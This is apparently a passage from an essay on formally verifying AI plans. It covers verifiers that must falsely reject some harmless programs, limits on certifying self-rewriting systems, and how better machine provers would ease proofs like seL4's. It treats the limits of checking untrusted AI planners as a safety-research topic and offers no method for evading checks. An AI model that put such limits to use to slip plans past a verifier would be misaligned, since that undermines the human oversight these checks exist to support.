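The theorem covers verifiers that may refuse plans, because the definition of safety allows them to abstain. The proof shows that such a verifier must refuse some harmless program. Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar result for planning, and their 2026 version adds one for judging whether a program ever enters a harmful state. A time limit doesn't help either. For any number of steps T, some program won't stop within T steps, and people can prove this in a few lines, but the verifier needs almost T steps to reach the same conclusion.

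The theorem shows that some false rejections are unavoidable, but rejecting the plans it constructs loses almost no practical capability. G does nothing useful, and if the verifier rejects it, people can use a one-line program that stops, which the verifier can accept. The construction also works only if a plan can run the verifier or a copy of it, which a table of gate settings can't do.

More realistic cases might arise if a planner writes software that calls the verifier, for example as part of a new AI system. Panigrahy and Sharan suggest, somewhat speculatively, that general-purpose systems might make such self-referential calls. They also say that a safe and trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. The theorem limits the verifier much more than the planner. Nobody has to trust the planner, so the proof doesn't rule out a planner that is better than people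 at every task.

Gumbau Mezquita argues more broadly that no algorithm can always tell whether a self-rewriting system that is safe now will still be safe after its next change. That seems right for a single certificate meant to last forever. But a design can require each new version to pass the check before it runs, and then people lose only the versions that can't be proved safe with the available resources.

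### What better machine provers change

In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that even fairly simple guarantees about software took a lot of highly specialised work. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system core that researchers in Australia proved correct in 2009. The proof has about 200,000 lines for about 8,700 lines of C code, and the project took roughly 20 person-years.

AI systems have become much better at writing formal proofs. In July 2024, Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaProof system had solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. A year later, the company Harmonic reported Lean proofs for five of the six problems from 2025. By late 2026, AI systems were also writing formal proofs of some new research results.

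Provers are unusually easy to train because the checker accepts or rejects every attempt. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that one AI model should translate the mathematical literature into formal statements while another tries to prove them, and that both should learn from the proofs the checker accepts. The prover would work only on mathematics and computer science, so it could become very skilled without learning much about the outside world.

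This reduces the work of finding and writing proofs. If AI reduced the labour behind a proof like seL4's by a factor of 100, 20 years of work would become about ten weeks. Many safe plans that now take too much work to prove would then pass.

Success at mathematical competitions may exaggerate the benefit, because the organisers choose problems with fairly short solutions, and an opaque plan may not have a short proof of safety. Chip design is a closer comparison. Omohundro notes that NVIDIA's H100 chip contains nearly 13,000 circuits designed by AI. He also discusses engineers who used brute-force search to verify a division circuit, which took seven and a half hours. Such a circuit has an exact specification, since every input has a correct output, but few plans outside computing have one.

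Better provers do little about the other difficulties. A long proof still takes a long time to check, even if an AI finds it instantly. People also have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. People at Google DeepMind translated the 2024 Olympiad problems into Lean by hand. The original seL4 proof assumed that the hardware and compiler worked correctly, and no proof could confirm that the hardware did.

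A better prover also can't help when a safe plan fails the check because the model is too vague. This happened to Plan B for the small reservoir when the engineers knew only a wide range for the chance of heavy rain. The plan's safety didn't follow from what they had put into the model, so there was no proof for an AI to find.
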